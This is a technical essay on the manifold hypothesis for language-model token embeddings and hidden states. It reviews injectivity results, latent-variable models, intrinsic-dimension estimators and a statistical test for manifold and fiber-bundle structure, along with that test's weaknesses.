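If a model could accept texts of any length, there would be a countable infinity of texts. Mabrok defines the set of hidden states this way, over all finite sequences of tokens. The bare hypothesis can then exclude some sets of states even without a limit on curvature, because a compact manifold that contains the states must also contain every point they approach. For instance, if the hidden states came arbitrarily close to every point of a flat square, no smooth compact curve could contain them all. But any experiment observes only finitely many states, so testing the hypothesis still requires bounds.

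In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in exact arithmetic, two different texts give different hidden states at their last tokens in GPT-type models, with probability 1 over the random starting weights. A large set of texts therefore almost certainly produces an equally large set of hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

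The proof fixes two texts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability 0. The proof constructs one choice of weights that gives the two texts different final hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate the two texts with probability 1, and because there are finitely many pairs of texts, they separate every pair with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

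They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same hidden state. The theorem does not cover quantization, which stores numbers with limited precision. At 16 bits per entry, a vector of 768 numbers has at most $2^{12{,}288}$ possible values, or about $10^{3{,}699}$. There are far more texts than that, so some must share a hidden state. Such collisions may be extremely rare among texts that anyone would write.

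The result establishes how many hidden states there are, but not their shape. If we shuffled the hidden states among the texts at random, the map would still be one-to-one. The hidden states also remain discrete at every step, because a fixed preceding text allows only one hidden state per vocabulary item at the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to recover a text from its hidden states. At each position, their algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state.

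The transformer can also process vectors that lie between tokens, and its output varies smoothly with them. These inputs form a continuous space, but ordinary text never uses the vectors between tokens. The space also has all 768 dimensions of the ambient space, whereas the manifold hypothesis requires a manifold of lower dimension.

Unlike the token embeddings, the hidden states in an experiment are a sample, so a p-value can refer to the population of texts they come from. States from the same text are not independent, so a test that assumes independence should use only one state per text.

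### Manifolds from latent variables

Another way to give the hypothesis content is to say where the manifold comes from. Whiteley and colleagues start with a latent space $\mathcal{Z}$, a set of hidden values with a distance between them. In their model, entry $j$ of data vector $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = X_j(Z_i) + \sigma E_{ij},$$

where $Z_i$ is a point drawn from $\mathcal{Z}$, each $X_j$ is a random function on $\mathcal{Z}$, and the last term is noise. The average correlation between the functions' values at two latent points determines a map $\phi$ into a space of possibly infinite dimension. The image of $\phi$ is what they call the manifold, and the data vectors are noisy random projections of points on it. If the correlation varies continuously, $\phi$ preserves the topology of $\mathcal{Z}$ exactly when some $X_j$ distinguishes each pair of latent points.

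Their first example is a set of 72 photographs of a car, taken 5 degrees apart around a circle. Each photograph is a vector of 110,592 pixel values, and the vectors form a bent loop. The set is finite, as a vocabulary is, but the claim that its vectors lie on a loop also applies to photographs outside the set. For example, it predicts roughly where the vector for a photograph taken at 2.5 degrees would fall.

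A finite dataset can also fail a test of the hypothesis if the latent space is named. Whiteley and colleagues used average daily temperatures in 265 towns to test whether distances along the data's manifold matched distances on the map. They compared each town's nearest neighbors in the data with its nearest neighbors on the ground. Agreement stopped improving at about 70%, which counted against a match. The shortest path through the data from Tallinn to Tripoli ran through Norway, Ireland and Spain. The hypothesis is meaningful here because the Earth's surface exists between the towns, even though nobody drew them from it at random.

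Whiteley and colleagues use "manifold" loosely. They acknowledge that $\mathcal{Z}$ need not resemble flat space anywhere, and they use a branching tree for data on flatworm cells. A tree is a stratified space whose branch points are singular. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also allows a latent space of three separate elements, whose image is three points. The model can therefore accommodate a stratified vocabulary as easily as a smooth one.

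Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, asks whether the model is a mechanistic explanation of manifold structure or mainly a flexible mathematical representation. For a vocabulary, the model is too flexible unless someone specifies $\mathcal{Z}$ in advance, because any embedding matrix fits if $\mathcal{Z}$ is the list of tokens.

Years and dates have obvious latent spaces. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley studied GPT-2's hidden states for the years 1900 to 1999, using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part that represents the year. The states lay along a curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match the number of years between two dates, because recent years were further apart. After they replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, the correlation between the two sets of distances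 was 0.99. They chose this scale after seeing the mismatch, so the order is stronger evidence than the distances. They studied dates of the year in a separate text-embedding model from OpenAI. The natural latent space for these dates is a circle, and the correlation was 0.97.

Naming a latent space for the whole vocabulary is much harder. Time runs continuously from 1950 to 1951, but nothing comparable connects "playground" to the fragment "aunder", or a comma to a Chinese character. Modell and Rubin-Delanchy acknowledge that guessing latent spaces by hand does not scale and may be difficult even for a single feature such as emotion. Under their theory, a feature with $m$ separate values produces $m$ separate points. A vocabulary that combines such features with years and colors could easily contain isolated points, curves and loops, so a latent-variable account of some tokens gives no reason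 to expect one manifold for all of them.

### A claim relative to scale and curvature

The claim that withstands the finite-set objection is that no manifold of a stated dimension, volume and reach passes within a stated error of the tokens. It concerns a range of distances and a limit on curvature. Robinson and colleagues come close to this claim when they conclude that the token embeddings either are not fiber bundles or have high curvature in places. Their title makes a stronger claim, which is true only if "the manifold hypothesis" includes a limit on curvature, as their own definition does.

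Even *A Type Theory of Sense*, which treats the rejection of the manifold hypothesis as established, says that every such verdict depends on an instrument and its resolution. In a small experiment that illustrates this, a language model wrote four continuations of a sentence about meeting people "near the bank", two about a financial bank and two about a river. Linking any two continuations closer than a threshold distance in an embedding space gave four groups at a threshold of 0.40, two at 0.60, matching the two meanings, and one at 0.70.

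Rejections of a manifold also depend on scale, but a rejection at one reach holds for every larger reach if the other limits stay the same. For example, if no manifold with a reach of at least 0.1 fits the tokens, then none with a reach of at least 0.2 does either, but one with a reach of 0.05 might. If the volume is unlimited, every vocabulary of distinct vectors fits some manifold once the required reach is small enough. The empirical question is how large the reach can be before the fit fails, and how that value compares with the distances between neighboring tokens.

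## Local dimension and how it is estimated

Local dimension depends on the distances at which we examine the tokens, as does how well a smooth surface fits them. Most methods estimate local dimension by measuring how fast the number of tokens inside a ball around a given token grows as the ball's radius increases.

### The volume law

In flat space of dimension $d$, a ball of radius $r$ has volume

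$$v = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\, r^d,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by $2^d$. Taking logarithms gives $\log v = d \log r + \text{constant}$, a straight line with slope $d$.

In a point cloud, we count points instead of measuring volume. If the points are evenly spread, the number within distance $r$ of a given point is proportional to the volume. Robinson and colleagues (2024) sort the distances from a token to all the others and plot $\log k$ against $\log r_k$, where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest token. This gives the volume-versus-radius curve. The volume each token represents is unknown, but it only shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope. Uneven density can change the slope, as the earlier example with density $1/r$ showed.

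The local dimension at a point $x$, over the range from $r_1$ to $r_2$, is the slope between those radii:

$$D(x; r_1, r_2) = \frac{\log N(x, r_2) - \log N(x, r_1)}{\log r_2 - \log r_1},$$

where $N(x,r)$ is the number of points within $r$ of $x$. For a continuous surface we could let both radii shrink to zero. In a finite vocabulary the count stops changing below the nearest neighbor, so every token would get dimension 0. The radii therefore have to be part of the definition.

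Robinson and colleagues estimate dimension by fitting a line to a middle band of neighbors, because small counts are noisy and large balls are affected by curvature and include points from other strata. For GPT-2, they start the band at the tenth token. They found that the right band is sensitive to the individual curve, and they adjusted its start to exclude points from other strata. The estimated dimension therefore depends partly on their judgment about where the strata are.

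### The curvature correction

On a curved surface, volume departs from the power law. Robinson and colleagues use the expansion

$$v = K r^n \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Ric}}{6(n+2)}\, r^2 + O(r^4)\right),$$

where $n$ is the local dimension and $K$ is a constant. $\mathrm{Ric}$ is the Ricci scalar curvature, which is positive on a sphere, zero on a plane and negative on a saddle. For small $r$, taking logarithms gives

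$$\log v \approx \log K + n \log r - \frac{\mathrm{Ric}}{6(n+2)}\, r^2.$$

The curve bends downward for positive curvature and upward for negative curvature. They fit a straight line to estimate $K$ and $n$, then estimate $\mathrm{Ric}$ from the curve's deviation from that line.

Curvature also changes the slope, which is about $n - \mathrm{Ric}\, r^2/(3(n+2))$ at radius $r$. A 20-dimensional sphere of radius $R$ has $\mathrm{Ric} = 380/R^2$, so at $r = R/2$ the slope is about 18.6 instead of 20.

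For non-numeric tokens, Robinson and colleagues report median curvatures of −63 in GPT-2 and −5,036 in Mistral 7B. These sizes are hard to compare across models, because doubling every vector in a model divides its curvature by four. The negative sign is also doubtful, because the curvature formula applies to distances measured along the surface, but the token counts use straight-line distances. On an ordinary sphere, the area within a straight-line distance $r$ of a point is exactly $\pi r^2$, so the formula gives zero curvature even though the sphere's curvature is positive. A sheet rolled into a pipe has zero Ricci scalar curvature, but straight lines cut through the inside of the pipe, so the area grows slightly faster than $r^2$ and the formula gives a negative value.

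Curvature is hard to estimate even on data of known geometry. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* tests estimates of volume, curvature and reach on data whose dimension is fixed in advance at 1 to 4, so it does not compare dimension estimators. Some of the data are 64-by-64-pixel images of shapes moved, rotated and rescaled in small steps. As the steps became finer, the volume estimates were the most stable. Curvature estimates varied more, and reach estimates had isolated spikes, because a single bad pair of points can determine the reach. Very fine steps could make curvature estimates worse, since neighboring images then differed mainly in how the shapes fell on the pixels.

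The same study estimated curvature on spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, using both its grid-based method and a method for unordered points. The grid-based method was substantially more accurate, even though the study used the true curvature to choose the best radius for the other method at each point. A vocabulary has no such grid, so its curvature estimates are much less trustworthy than its dimension estimates.

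### The maximum likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, start from a probability model for the distances. Suppose that the density of points has a constant value $f$ within a small radius $R$ of $x$. As a ball around $x$ grows, it takes in points at the rate

$$\lambda(t) = f V_d\, d\, t^{d-1},$$

where $t$ is its radius and $V_d$ is the volume of a unit ball. If the points arrive as a Poisson process, meaning independently at this rate, the log-likelihood of finding $N$ points at distances $T_1, \dots, T_N$ is

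$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \lambda(T_j) - f V_d R^d.$$

The best values of $f$ and $d$ make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $f V_d R^d = N$, so the expected number of points equals the observed number. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{d} + N\frac{V_d'}{V_d} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log T_j - f V_d R^d \left(\log R + \frac{V_d'}{V_d}\right) = 0.$$

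Replacing $f V_d R^d$ with $N$ cancels both terms in $V_d'$ and leaves $N/d = \sum_j \log(R/T_j)$. The density has dropped out. If $R$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbor, the estimate is

$$\hat d_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so a point's neighbors are at similar distances from it. The logarithms of the ratios between those distances are therefore small, which makes the estimated dimension large.

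Levina and Bickel show that, under the model, this formula overestimates the dimension by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, so dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias. The variance of the corrected estimate is $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbors, its standard deviation is about 24% of the dimension, and reducing it to 10% requires 103 neighbors. They greatly reduce this error by averaging over all the points, which they can do only because they assume that all the points come from one manifold. Estimates for individual tokens aren't averaged this way, so even if every token had a true dimension of 10, estimates from 20 neighbors would commonly range from about 7.6 to 12.4.

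### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, a method that uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbors. TwoNN requires the density to be constant only out to the second neighbor.

The ball that reaches the first neighbor has volume $V_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the two neighbors has volume $V_d(r_2^d - r_1^d)$. If the density is constant, these volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, so the probability that the shell is more than $a$ times as large as the ball is $1/(1+a)$.

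With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the ratio of the two volumes is $\mu^d - 1$. Setting $a = x^d - 1$ gives the probability that $\mu$ exceeds $x$:

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios up to $\mu$, then $-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \log \mu$. TwoNN sorts the observed ratios, plots the left side against $\log \mu$ and fits a line through the origin. The slope of this line is the estimated dimension $d$.

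A few very large ratios can tilt this line. Facco and colleagues tested a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers and got an estimate of 6.05. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised the estimate to 22.16 but barely changed the results for more regular data.

TwoNN needs ratios from many points, so a single point's ratio is not enough for a useful estimate of dimension. *Less is More* applies TwoNN separately to each hidden state's 128 nearest neighbors, or 64 in a smaller experiment, to get a local estimate. Cutting out a neighborhood creates an artificial edge, and points near that edge may lose their true nearest neighbors.

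### An example by hand

In an invented example, a token's five nearest neighbors are at distances 1.00, 1.25, 1.60, 1.80 and 2.00. The logarithms of 2.00 divided by each of the first four distances are 0.693, 0.470, 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to 1.492. The maximum likelihood estimate is $4/1.492 = 2.7$, or $3/1.492 = 2.0$ with the bias correction. A line fitted to the five points of the volume-versus-radius curve has a slope of 2.2.

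For TwoNN we need more tokens. The token above has a ratio of $1.25/1.00 = 1.25$. Suppose four others have ratios of 1.10, 1.60, 1.90 and 3.00.

| Ratio $\mu$ | $\log \mu$ | Share up to $\mu$ | $-\log(1-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.60 | 0.470 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.90 | 0.642 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 3.00 | 1.099 | 1.0 | infinite |

The last row must be dropped because its final entry is infinite. The line through the origin that best fits the other four rows has a slope of 2.3.

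Now suppose the first token has a near-duplicate at distance 0.001 instead of a neighbor at 1.00. The first logarithm rises from 0.693 to 7.601, and the corrected maximum likelihood estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.36. An exact duplicate makes the logarithm infinite and the estimate zero. *Less is More* removes exact duplicates before estimating, but not near-duplicates. TwoNN's trimming helps if near-duplicates affect fewer than 10% of the points.

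### Too few points in high dimensions

Suppose that 50,257 points, as many as GPT-2 has tokens, are evenly spread through a ball of radius 1. A smaller ball around the center needs a radius of about 0.014 to hold ten of them in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 dimensions and 0.89 in 70. In 20 or 70 dimensions, the "local" neighborhood therefore extends most of the way to the edge of the larger ball. To have ten points within 0.1 of the center, we would need 1,000 points in total in two dimensions and $10^{21}$ in 20.

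Large neighborhoods also reach edges, which lowers the slope. For a point at distance $h$ from the straight edge of a flat two-dimensional region, the slope is 2 up to radius $h$, falls to about 1.64 near $1.6h$, then climbs back toward 2. Points near an edge are common in high dimensions, where 88% of a 20-dimensional ball's volume lies within a tenth of its radius from the surface, compared with 19% of a disc's area.

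Both effects tend to make distance-based estimates too low. Levina and Bickel found that edges were the smaller problem and that removing edge points did not significantly improve the estimates. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) also attributes low estimates in high dimensions to neighborhoods that take up a sizable fraction of the space.

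Estimates can also be too high. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, compared a six-dimensional sphere with the space of rotations in four dimensions, which also has dimension 6. With many neighbors, maximum likelihood estimates were too low for the sphere and too high for the rotations, so no single correction could fix both.

Some methods also have an upper limit on the dimension they can estimate. Local principal component analysis (PCA) counts the directions that account for most of the variance among a point's neighbors, so it can't find more dimensions than there are neighbors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* used this kind of method with 1,200 neighbors, enough to avoid the limit for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the estimate also depends on the rule for deciding which directions to count. On a flat 20-dimensional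 space, Binnie and colleagues got estimates from 1 to 20 using eight common rules at their default settings.

### Noise and curvature

Noise mainly affects estimates at small radii, where it can raise them toward the ambient dimension. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. On subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the plane's dimension of 2. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because the neighbors were closer together, so the noise had more effect.

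One way to reduce the effect of noise is to skip the closest neighbors. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) generalizes TwoNN to use the ratio of distances to any two neighbors, such as the tenth and twentieth. The resulting estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and can show how dimension changes with scale. Huang and colleagues tested this approach on 24 manifolds with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbors. Replacing a ratio based on the nearest neighbor with Gride's ratio reduced the mean error of a more elaborate estimator from 27.7% to 17.6%.

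Skipping close neighbors means using larger radii, where curvature matters more. On curved two-dimensional surfaces, Binnie and colleagues found that the maximum likelihood estimator tended to give slightly low values as curvature or neighborhood size grew. Local PCA tended to overestimate the dimension, because a bent surface extends outside its tangent plane. On a torus with large neighborhoods, local PCA assigned dimension 3 to points on the inner side.

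### Results on data of known dimension

The estimators work well on simple, low-dimensional data and much less well elsewhere:

| Data | Points | True dimension | Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled-up sheet | 1,000 | 2 | Maximum likelihood | 2.1 | Levina and Bickel |
| Rolled-up sheet | 2,500 | 2 | TwoNN | 2.0 | Facco and colleagues |
| Cube with opposite faces joined | 2,500 | 14 | TwoNN | 13.9 | Facco and colleagues |
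| Cube | 5,000 | 70 | Local PCA, eight rules | 1 to 55 | Binnie and colleagues |

The 14-dimensional cube shows how much edges can matter. With its opposite faces joined, it has none, and TwoNN is almost exactly right.

Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators struggled above about six dimensions, and that none did consistently well on their curved or unevenly sampled datasets. Accuracy improved only slowly as they increased the sample from 625 to 5,000 points. Some methods looked accurate only because their settings had been tuned to the known dimension, which isn't possible with token embeddings. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found substantial bias for most methods on strongly curved manifolds, even with 2,000 points. *HomID* (2025) reports that most of the synthetic datasets used for testing are simple and low-dimensional, so real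 data may be harder still.

DANCo, one of the more accurate methods in high dimensions, compares the data with simulated points from balls of each candidate dimension. It uses both distances and angles between neighbors, because distance-based estimates tend to be too low and angle-based estimates too high, so the errors partly cancel. DANCo is less accurate when the data don't resemble the simulated balls. Huang and colleagues generated 70-dimensional data whose points varied widely in their distance from the center, and DANCo estimated a dimension of 22.8. After they removed the variation in distance, the estimate was 71.9. Token embeddings also vary in length, so comparing them with balls could give inaccurate estimates too.

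### Position and scale

Levina and Bickel give an example of how much the choice of radii can matter. They estimated the dimension of a set of 481 video frames of a rotating hand from how quickly the number of pairs of frames within a given distance grew with that distance. The logarithmic plot had two straight parts. The part at short distances gave a dimension of 19.7, which they considered clearly unreasonable, and the part at longer distances gave 3.9.

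Facco and colleagues suggest looking for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. In their example of a noisy plane, the estimate plateaus at 2 because the data vary substantially in only two directions. At smaller scales, noise raises the estimate, and with very few points the estimate falls toward 1, since any two points lie on a line. A plateau is a good reason to report one number, provided that the radii covered by the plateau are also reported. Without a plateau, the estimate should be reported as a function of scale.

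The same number of neighbors reaches different distances around different tokens, so stating only the number leaves the scale of the estimate unclear. On the long strip of paper from earlier, if 50 neighbors fit within a small part of the width at one end but stretch far along the strip at the other, the estimate will be near 2 at the first end and near 1 at the second, even though the local dimension at any fixed radius could be the same at both. Using the same radii for every token avoids this problem, but tokens in sparse regions may then have too few neighbors for a reliable estimate.

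## Testing for a manifold by counting neighbors

The slope of a token's volume-versus-radius curve estimates its local dimension. The curve can also be used to test for a manifold, because it should be nearly straight close to a point on a smooth manifold. Robinson and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. At every token, they test two null hypotheses: that its neighborhood comes from a manifold, and that it comes from a fiber bundle. They treat a rejection as evidence of an irregularity near the token and a failure to reject as uninformative.

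### Theorem 1

The test relies on a theorem about volume in a fiber bundle. Let $T$ be a compact manifold, possibly with a boundary, and let $p: T \to S$ be the map that splits it locally into a base $S$ and a fiber. A smooth embedding places $T$ in the model's ambient space with reach $\tau$. Write $V(r)$ for the volume of the part of $T$ within distance $r$ of a given point. Theorem 1 states that each point has a radius $\rho \le \tau$ such that, for small $r$,

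$$V(r) = \begin{cases} O(r^{\dim T}) & \text{if } r \le \rho, \\ V(\rho) + O\big((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\big) & \text{if } r \ge \rho, \end{cases}$$

where $O(r^n)$ means at most a constant times $r^n$.

A small ball fits inside the bundle in every direction, so its volume grows with the full dimension of $T$. A larger ball extends past the fiber and gains volume only along the base, which has a lower dimension. Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with the long strip, where the slope falls from 2 to 1. A manifold is the special case in which each fiber is a single point, so the base has the same dimension as $T$ and there is only one slope.

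Robinson and colleagues derive two rules from the theorem, both for radii below the reach:

- Any change of slope counts against a manifold.
- Only an increase in slope counts against a fiber bundle.

In the example of the line that widens into a strip, a ball around a point on the line grows with slope 1 until it reaches the strip and then grows faster, so the second rule rejects a bundle there. A ball around a point well inside the strip shows only falling slopes, so the rule does not reject a bundle at that point, even though the space is the same.

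The second rule requires more than the theorem guarantees. Consider a point at distance $h$ from one end of a long line segment. The segment is a smooth manifold with boundary and has infinite reach, so the theorem covers it. The length within $r$ of the point is $2r$ up to $r = h$ and $r + h$ after that, which fits the theorem exactly. But on logarithmic axes the slope drops from 1 to 0.5 at $r = h$, then increases as $r/(r+h)$, reaching 0.75 at $r = 3h$.

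The strip has the same problem away from its midline. For a point 1 unit from one edge and 10 units from the other, the slope starts at 2, falls to 1.64, rises to 1.89 just before the disc reaches the far edge, and then declines toward 1. Such increases are small and may often go undetected, since in 20 dimensions a single flat edge lowers the slope by only about 0.3. But because they can occur, an increase in slope does not strictly rule out a bundle.

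### The procedure

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of tokens and store the distances in a matrix.
2. Sort each column to get the distances $r_1, r_2, \dots$ from a token to its neighbors, which give its volume-versus-radius curve.
3. Choose a range of neighbor counts to examine.
4. Estimate the slope at each neighbor from three points on the curve. In its simplest form, the estimate is
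$$m_k = \frac{\log(k+1) - \log(k-1)}{\log r_{k+1} - \log r_{k-1}}.$$
5. Compare the slopes in two adjacent windows of neighbors with a two-sample t-test. This test divides the difference between the windows' mean slopes by the standard error of that difference.
6. Adjust for the number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, then apply the two rules.

Robinson and colleagues run the bundle test at two changes of slope, one at a smaller radius and one at a larger radius. With the manifold test, this makes three tests per token.

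The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests and an error rate of $\alpha$, it compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The chance of one or more false rejections is at most $\alpha$, provided the p-values are valid. The tests don't have to be independent, which matters here because nearby tokens share most of their neighbors.

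This guarantee covers only the tests in the list. If the list has one test for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $\alpha = 0.001$, the smallest p-value must be below about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for any test to be rejected. If each token's windows were instead corrected as a separate list, we would expect up to about 50 false rejections across the vocabulary at the same $\alpha$. A count of rejected tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests the correction covered.

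Robinson and colleagues needed about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor, almost all of it to compute the distances. GPT-2's distance matrix has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The matrix for Gemma 4's 262,144 tokens would take up 550 gigabytes, but a program could avoid storing it all by processing and discarding one column at a time.

### Checks on artificial shapes

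Robinson and colleagues tried the test on three shapes in three-dimensional space. On a sphere, it correctly gave no rejections. But a sphere is an unusually easy case, because its area follows an exact $\pi r^2$ law, which makes the volume-versus-radius curve straight all the way to the opposite side.

Spheres of higher dimension don't have this property, and they show a problem that the check on the ordinary sphere could not have revealed. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the slope starts at 20 and falls to about 14.9 when $r$ equals the reach, even though the sphere is a smooth manifold with no edges or singular points. The rules allow these radii, but the theorem gives a single slope only in the limit of small radii, and a radius below the reach isn't always small enough.

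The second check used 1,200 points sampled from a surface that tapers to a sharp cusp and also has a boundary. The test found the cusp but missed the boundary. A boundary lowers the slope only slightly, which is hard to detect in a sample of this size.

A cusp can change the slope much more. On a horn-shaped surface whose width is proportional to the square of the distance from its tip, the area within $r$ of the tip grows as $r^3$, so the slope there is 3 even though the surface is two-dimensional. At a point near the tip, the slope is 2 for very small radii. It falls to about 1 once the ball is wider than the horn, because the horn then resembles a thin tube. It rises toward 3 when the ball extends far beyond the tip. At the tip itself, the slope is 3 at all small radii, so a test for changes in slope would detect the cusp from nearby points but not from the tip.

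The third shape was a lollipop, sampled at 3,000 points. There were 75 low p-values near the free end of the stick, where the space is still a manifold with boundary, and 58 at the join. The end of a stick is easier to detect than the edge of a surface because the slope falls by half near the end, as it does for the line segment. A low p-value can therefore mean that a token is near an edge rather than a singular point.

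The bundle test rejected at only two of the 3,000 points. The lollipop is clearly not a bundle, so the test seems to have little power even in three dimensions. A small number of rejections in a vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the remaining tokens resemble a bundle.

*Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026) found a similar limitation with a square room joined to a winding corridor. They sampled positions in both and examined the growth curve at three of them. In the middle of the room, the slope was 2. Partway along the corridor, it started at 1 and rose at a radius of about 0.3, where the ball began to include part of the room. At the junction, which is the singular point, the slope stayed near 2, so an estimate of local dimension could easily miss the singularity.

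The number of points within $r$ of the junction of the room and the corridor is roughly $ar^2 + br$, where the first term comes from the room and the second from the corridor. If the room contains many more points, the first term dominates except at very small radii, where the sample may have too few points to test. The change in slope is clearest at ordinary points further along the corridor, so a rejection at a token means only that the irregularity is somewhere within the radius at which the slope changed.

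### Uneven density

The test counts tokens instead of measuring volume, so a change in how densely the tokens are packed can look like a change in dimension. Take points along a straight line, and suppose that the density is 1 within a distance of 1 from a given point and 10 beyond it. The expected number of points within $r$ is

$$N(r) = \begin{cases} 2r & \text{if } r \le 1, \\ 2 + 20(r-1) & \text{if } r > 1. \end{cases}$$

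The slope is 1 up to $r = 1$, jumps to $r N'(r)/N(r) = 20/2 = 10$ just beyond it, and then falls back toward 1, reaching 2.5 at $r = 1.5$. Someone who saw only the curve might conclude that a one-dimensional piece joins a ten-dimensional one. Both rules would reject, although the line has no curvature, no nearby edges and no singular points.

The theorem allows uneven density, since its smooth volume form can weight some places more than others. But it describes growth only at small radii, where any smooth density is nearly constant. If we replace the sudden jump on the line with a very steep but smooth rise, the example satisfies every assumption of the theorem, and the slope still climbs to nearly 10 around $r = 1$. The reach does not limit how fast the density can change, so keeping the radius below the reach does not prevent this error.

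In a vocabulary, a token in a sparse region beside a dense cluster would produce the same pattern. We can attribute a rise in slope to dimension only if we know that the density is roughly constant out to that radius. Curry and colleagues make this assumption explicitly when they apply the method to a game-playing model. They treat the density as an unknown constant and absorb it into the intercept of the fitted line.

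They plotted growth curves for eight of that model's observations. In four, the slope fell and then rose, which they interpreted as lower-dimensional "flares" sticking out of a higher-dimensional bulk. A nearby edge, as on the line segment, or a dense cluster some distance away would produce the same pattern, so the curves alone are not enough to identify a flare.

### The t-test's assumptions

A two-sample t-test assumes that the slopes in each window are independent and that their averages are close to normally distributed. Neither assumption holds well here, even for points scattered evenly over flat space.

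Consider the gap $g_k = \log r_{k+1} - \log r_k$ between consecutive neighbors. Under the probability model that Levina and Bickel used for their estimator, the gaps are independent, and $g_k$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/(kd)$, where $d$ is the dimension. For large $k$, the numerator of the three-point slope is about $2/k$, while the denominator is the sum of two gaps. This gives

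$$m_k \approx \frac{2d}{E_1 + E_2},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The sum $E_1 + E_2$ is sometimes close to zero, and the slope is then enormous. The median slope is about $1.2d$, the mean is $2d$ and the variance is infinite. About one slope in 57 is more than ten times the true dimension. An average over a short window depends heavily on whether it happens to contain one of these outliers.

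The slopes aren't independent either. The estimates $m_k$ and $m_{k+1}$ both use the gap between neighbors $k$ and $k+1$, so each slope shares half its data with the next. If a researcher avoided the infinite variance by comparing the sums of gaps instead of their reciprocals, consecutive sums, rescaled to have equal means, would have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula would then make the standard error too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, and a true p-value of 0.02 would appear as 0.001.

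Outliers often have the opposite effect, because they inflate the standard error and make a t-test less likely to reject. Which effect is larger depends on the window length and on how far into the tail the threshold lies. The Holm–Bonferroni method cannot correct for either problem, because it assumes the individual p-values are valid.

The same model leads to a better test. If each gap is used only once, the values $k g_k$ are independent and have the same exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The ratio of their averages in two separate windows of $n$ gaps then follows an F distribution with $2n$ and $2n$ degrees of freedom, which gives exact p-values without assuming normality. Uneven density would still show up as a change of dimension.

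The F distribution also determines how large a change must be before we can detect it. With 20 gaps in each window, the average gaps must differ by a factor of about 2.9 to give a p-value below 0.001, and by a factor of about 6.7 to remain significant after correcting for 50,257 tokens. Using longer windows lets us detect smaller changes, but they cover a wider range of radii and may blur the point where the slope changes.

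### The reach and the choice of radii

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the reach is hard to estimate from data. They chose a value by inspecting the plots of a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, they say, any manifold that fits the data well will have high curvature.

A small reach can also come from two nearly flat parts of a folded sheet that lie a small distance $g$ apart, so it does not always imply high curvature. The number of points within distance $r$ of a token grows with slope 2 until $r = g$, where the ball reaches the other part and the slope jumps to 4. An investigator who overestimated the reach would count this jump as a violation, even though the sheet is smooth and may bend sharply only in a distant fold.

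Choosing the radii by inspection can also bias the test, because the same curves are then used both to set it up and to carry it out. The t-test assumes that the windows were fixed in advance, so placing them where a corner is visible makes the p-value too small. This bias could be slight if one range is used for all tokens, because a few sampled plots can't show where every token's curve bends.

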